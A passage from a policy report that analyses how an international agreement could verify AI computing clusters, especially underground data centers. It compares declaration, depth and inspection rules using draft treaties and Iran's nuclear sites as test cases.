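Scher and colleagues provide the most detailed draft agreement, which covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to move such clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. It would also have to submit a register of their locations, chip types and quantities, with serial numbers where available, and update it at least every 90 days. The draft bans deliberate concealment from national technical means, using language from the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

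If there were credible information about dangerous AI activity at a site, the government concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a request from the agreement's Executive Council, compared with the 24 days allowed under the 2015 Iran deal. But all the council's members would have to agree to the inspection, and the first two would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want anomalies in computing use to trigger challenge inspections automatically, because states have tended not to request them when the suspected violator had a powerful ally.

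The draft also authorises governments to seize or destroy AI hardware as a last resort, if they have credible evidence that somebody is using it to develop superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Training beyond the limits without permission would count as an attempt to develop superintelligence. The draft thus presumes a dangerous purpose when someone breaks a limit, whereas the depth rule would presume concealment from the choice of site. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 American attack on Fordow as a precedent, but it is an awkward one for an agreement built on declarations, because Iran had declared Fordow and inspectors had been there twelve days before the attack.

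None of the draft's articles on declared facilities, concealment or the use of force mentions burial. According to the commentary, gathering chips in fewer places makes them easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. The same concern motivates the depth rule. According to an appendix, a state trying to bury the transmission lines to a secret data center would need a long time, and satellites could see the work.

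Daley sketches a narrower agreement in which the United States and China would prohibit any training run above a set size unless its developer declared it in advance and let monitors observe it. The duty applies to the training run, whether the chips are underground or on the surface. Brookings discusses underground sites as protection for the owner, not as a problem for verification. The published texts are therefore closer to the declaration rule than to the depth rule.

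### The case for early inspection

The MIRI draft's article on declared facilities doesn't require a government to give notice when it decides to build a new one, a gap that matters especially for underground sites. A government must give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, and the agreement's technical body has to approve the move. A government could therefore spend five years digging and declare the site two weeks before the chips arrived, whereas the original Code 3.1 required 180 days' notice.

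The inspection rule would close this gap by adding two requirements, based on lessons from Iran, to Modified Code 3.1. A declaration would have to give the exact location, and inspectors would have to see the halls early. The rock would still protect an honest owner's site, and other governments would know what was inside.

Requiring a visit before chips arrive also avoids the dispute over dates that the IAEA had with Iran. It is much easier to establish whether inspectors visited a hall before its chips arrived than when a government decided to build it. If inspectors find chips in a deep hall that no inspector had visited, the owner has broken the rule, regardless of when the government decided to build.

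Arms control offers precedents for parts of this. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union included a classified exchange of site coordinates and diagrams, so a government can give inspectors an exact location without publishing it. For thirteen years under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, though they weren't allowed inside. The same method would suit checking that no chips leave a mine with one entrance. But unlike a missile, a trained model can leave through a data cable, so inspectors at a data center would also need access to the halls.

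The main objection is that the rule is hardest on the owners with the most to fear. Someone who buried a data center to protect it from air raids would have to give foreigners a plan of the site. Daley adds that monitoring could reveal how fast a state can mobilise its computing capacity, where the bottlenecks are and which sites support national security work. He describes a cycle in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and political opponents use those doubts to demand more access, which makes the fear worse. If the site is underground, opponents could always claim that it has a sealed hall nobody has found.

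Daley proposes to slow the cycle by designing monitoring that reveals little beyond compliance, and by letting the inspected government check what inspectors collected and kept. This seems feasible for power readings and chip counts, but is harder for a tunnel's layout, which is as useful to an attacker as to an inspector.

The MIRI draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter for national security and relies more on automated checks there. Governments would probably call many of their deep sites sensitive, so an exemption for sensitive sites would cover many of the places where inspectors most need to walk through the halls.

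### Five sites under the three rules

The table applies the rules to four moments in Iran's nuclear programme and to one invented data center. The verdicts are this report's own analysis, not findings by the IAEA or any government. For the nuclear plants, centrifuges take the place of chips. The depth limit is an arbitrary 50 metres, which Fordow exceeds and the shallower Natanz halls do not.

The hypothetical site is a disused limestone mine, 60 metres down, where a company plans to install 20,000 H100s. On the day the company decides to go ahead, the government declares the site and supplies its coordinates and drawings. Inspectors walk through the empty halls before the first chip arrives.

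| Site and date | Declaration rule | Depth rule | Inspection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz, August 2002 | Concealed | Allowed | Broken: no notice |
| Fordow, early September 2009 | Concealed | Forbidden or presumed concealed | Broken: no notice |
| Fordow, January 2023 | Not concealed | Forbidden or presumed concealed | Notice was late, but inspectors came before the centrifuges |
| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant, 12 June 2025 | Not concealed | No verdict, because the depth is unknown | Broken: no exact location, design or visit |
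| Invented data center in a mine | Not concealed | Forbidden or presumed concealed | Met |

The Isfahan plant is the hardest case for the declaration rule. Under the rule, it would no longer count as concealed from the day Iran announced it, although inspectors still could not locate it more than a year later. Fordow is also a problem, because it would count as concealed on 20 September 2009 but not the next day, when Iran sent its letter. A government could therefore keep a site secret until exposure seemed near and then declare it. The agreement would need a separate penalty for late notice. It would also need an early deadline, since Iran could argue that its declaration of Natanz was not yet due in 2002.

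The depth rule allows Natanz, a secret plant for more than 50,000 centrifuges, because its halls are too shallow. A threshold shallow enough to cover them would probably cover Pionen as well. Under the same rule, Fordow in 2023 is presumed concealed, even though inspectors noticed a change in its pipes within five days. The rule's supporters could reply that they want to forbid such a plant whether or not it is called concealed. That position is coherent, and the 2015 deal's limits on Fordow were similar, but it is a reason to limit deep sites and doesn't justify calling a declared one concealed.

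The mine is another difficult case for the depth rule. Its 20,000 chips would draw about 26 megawatts, and an attacker could stop them without reaching the halls. If the company put the same chips in an undeclared warehouse, the depth rule would not count them as concealed.

The inspection rule gives the most sensible results here, but its supporters would still dislike some of them. The only violation it identifies at Fordow in 2023 is a late letter from 2009, although the plant is enriching uranium to 60%. Rules about notice and access don't limit what happens inside a site, so the agreement would have to limit that separately. In the mine, inspectors could find every hall on the drawings empty and still miss a gallery that miners had sealed decades earlier. The rule would need to require a survey for cavities and a meter on the power supply before inspectors could clear an old mine.

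Another weakness of the rule is that an attacker can prevent a government from complying with it, as Israel did when its attack stopped the first visit to the Isfahan plant. A fair version would suspend the visit deadline during an attack but still require the government to hand over the location and drawings.

A government that accepted the inspection rule might still worry about a deep site it could not stop. One answer would be to limit the number of chips underground instead of the depth. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, 10,000 H100s would take about three years and two months to perform 10^27 operations, which leaves time for sanctions or diplomacy. The same chips would reach 10^24 in 28 hours, so a cap of that size would do little to support an agreement with a low compute limit. The cap would also fail if a government could link several buried sites to train one model.
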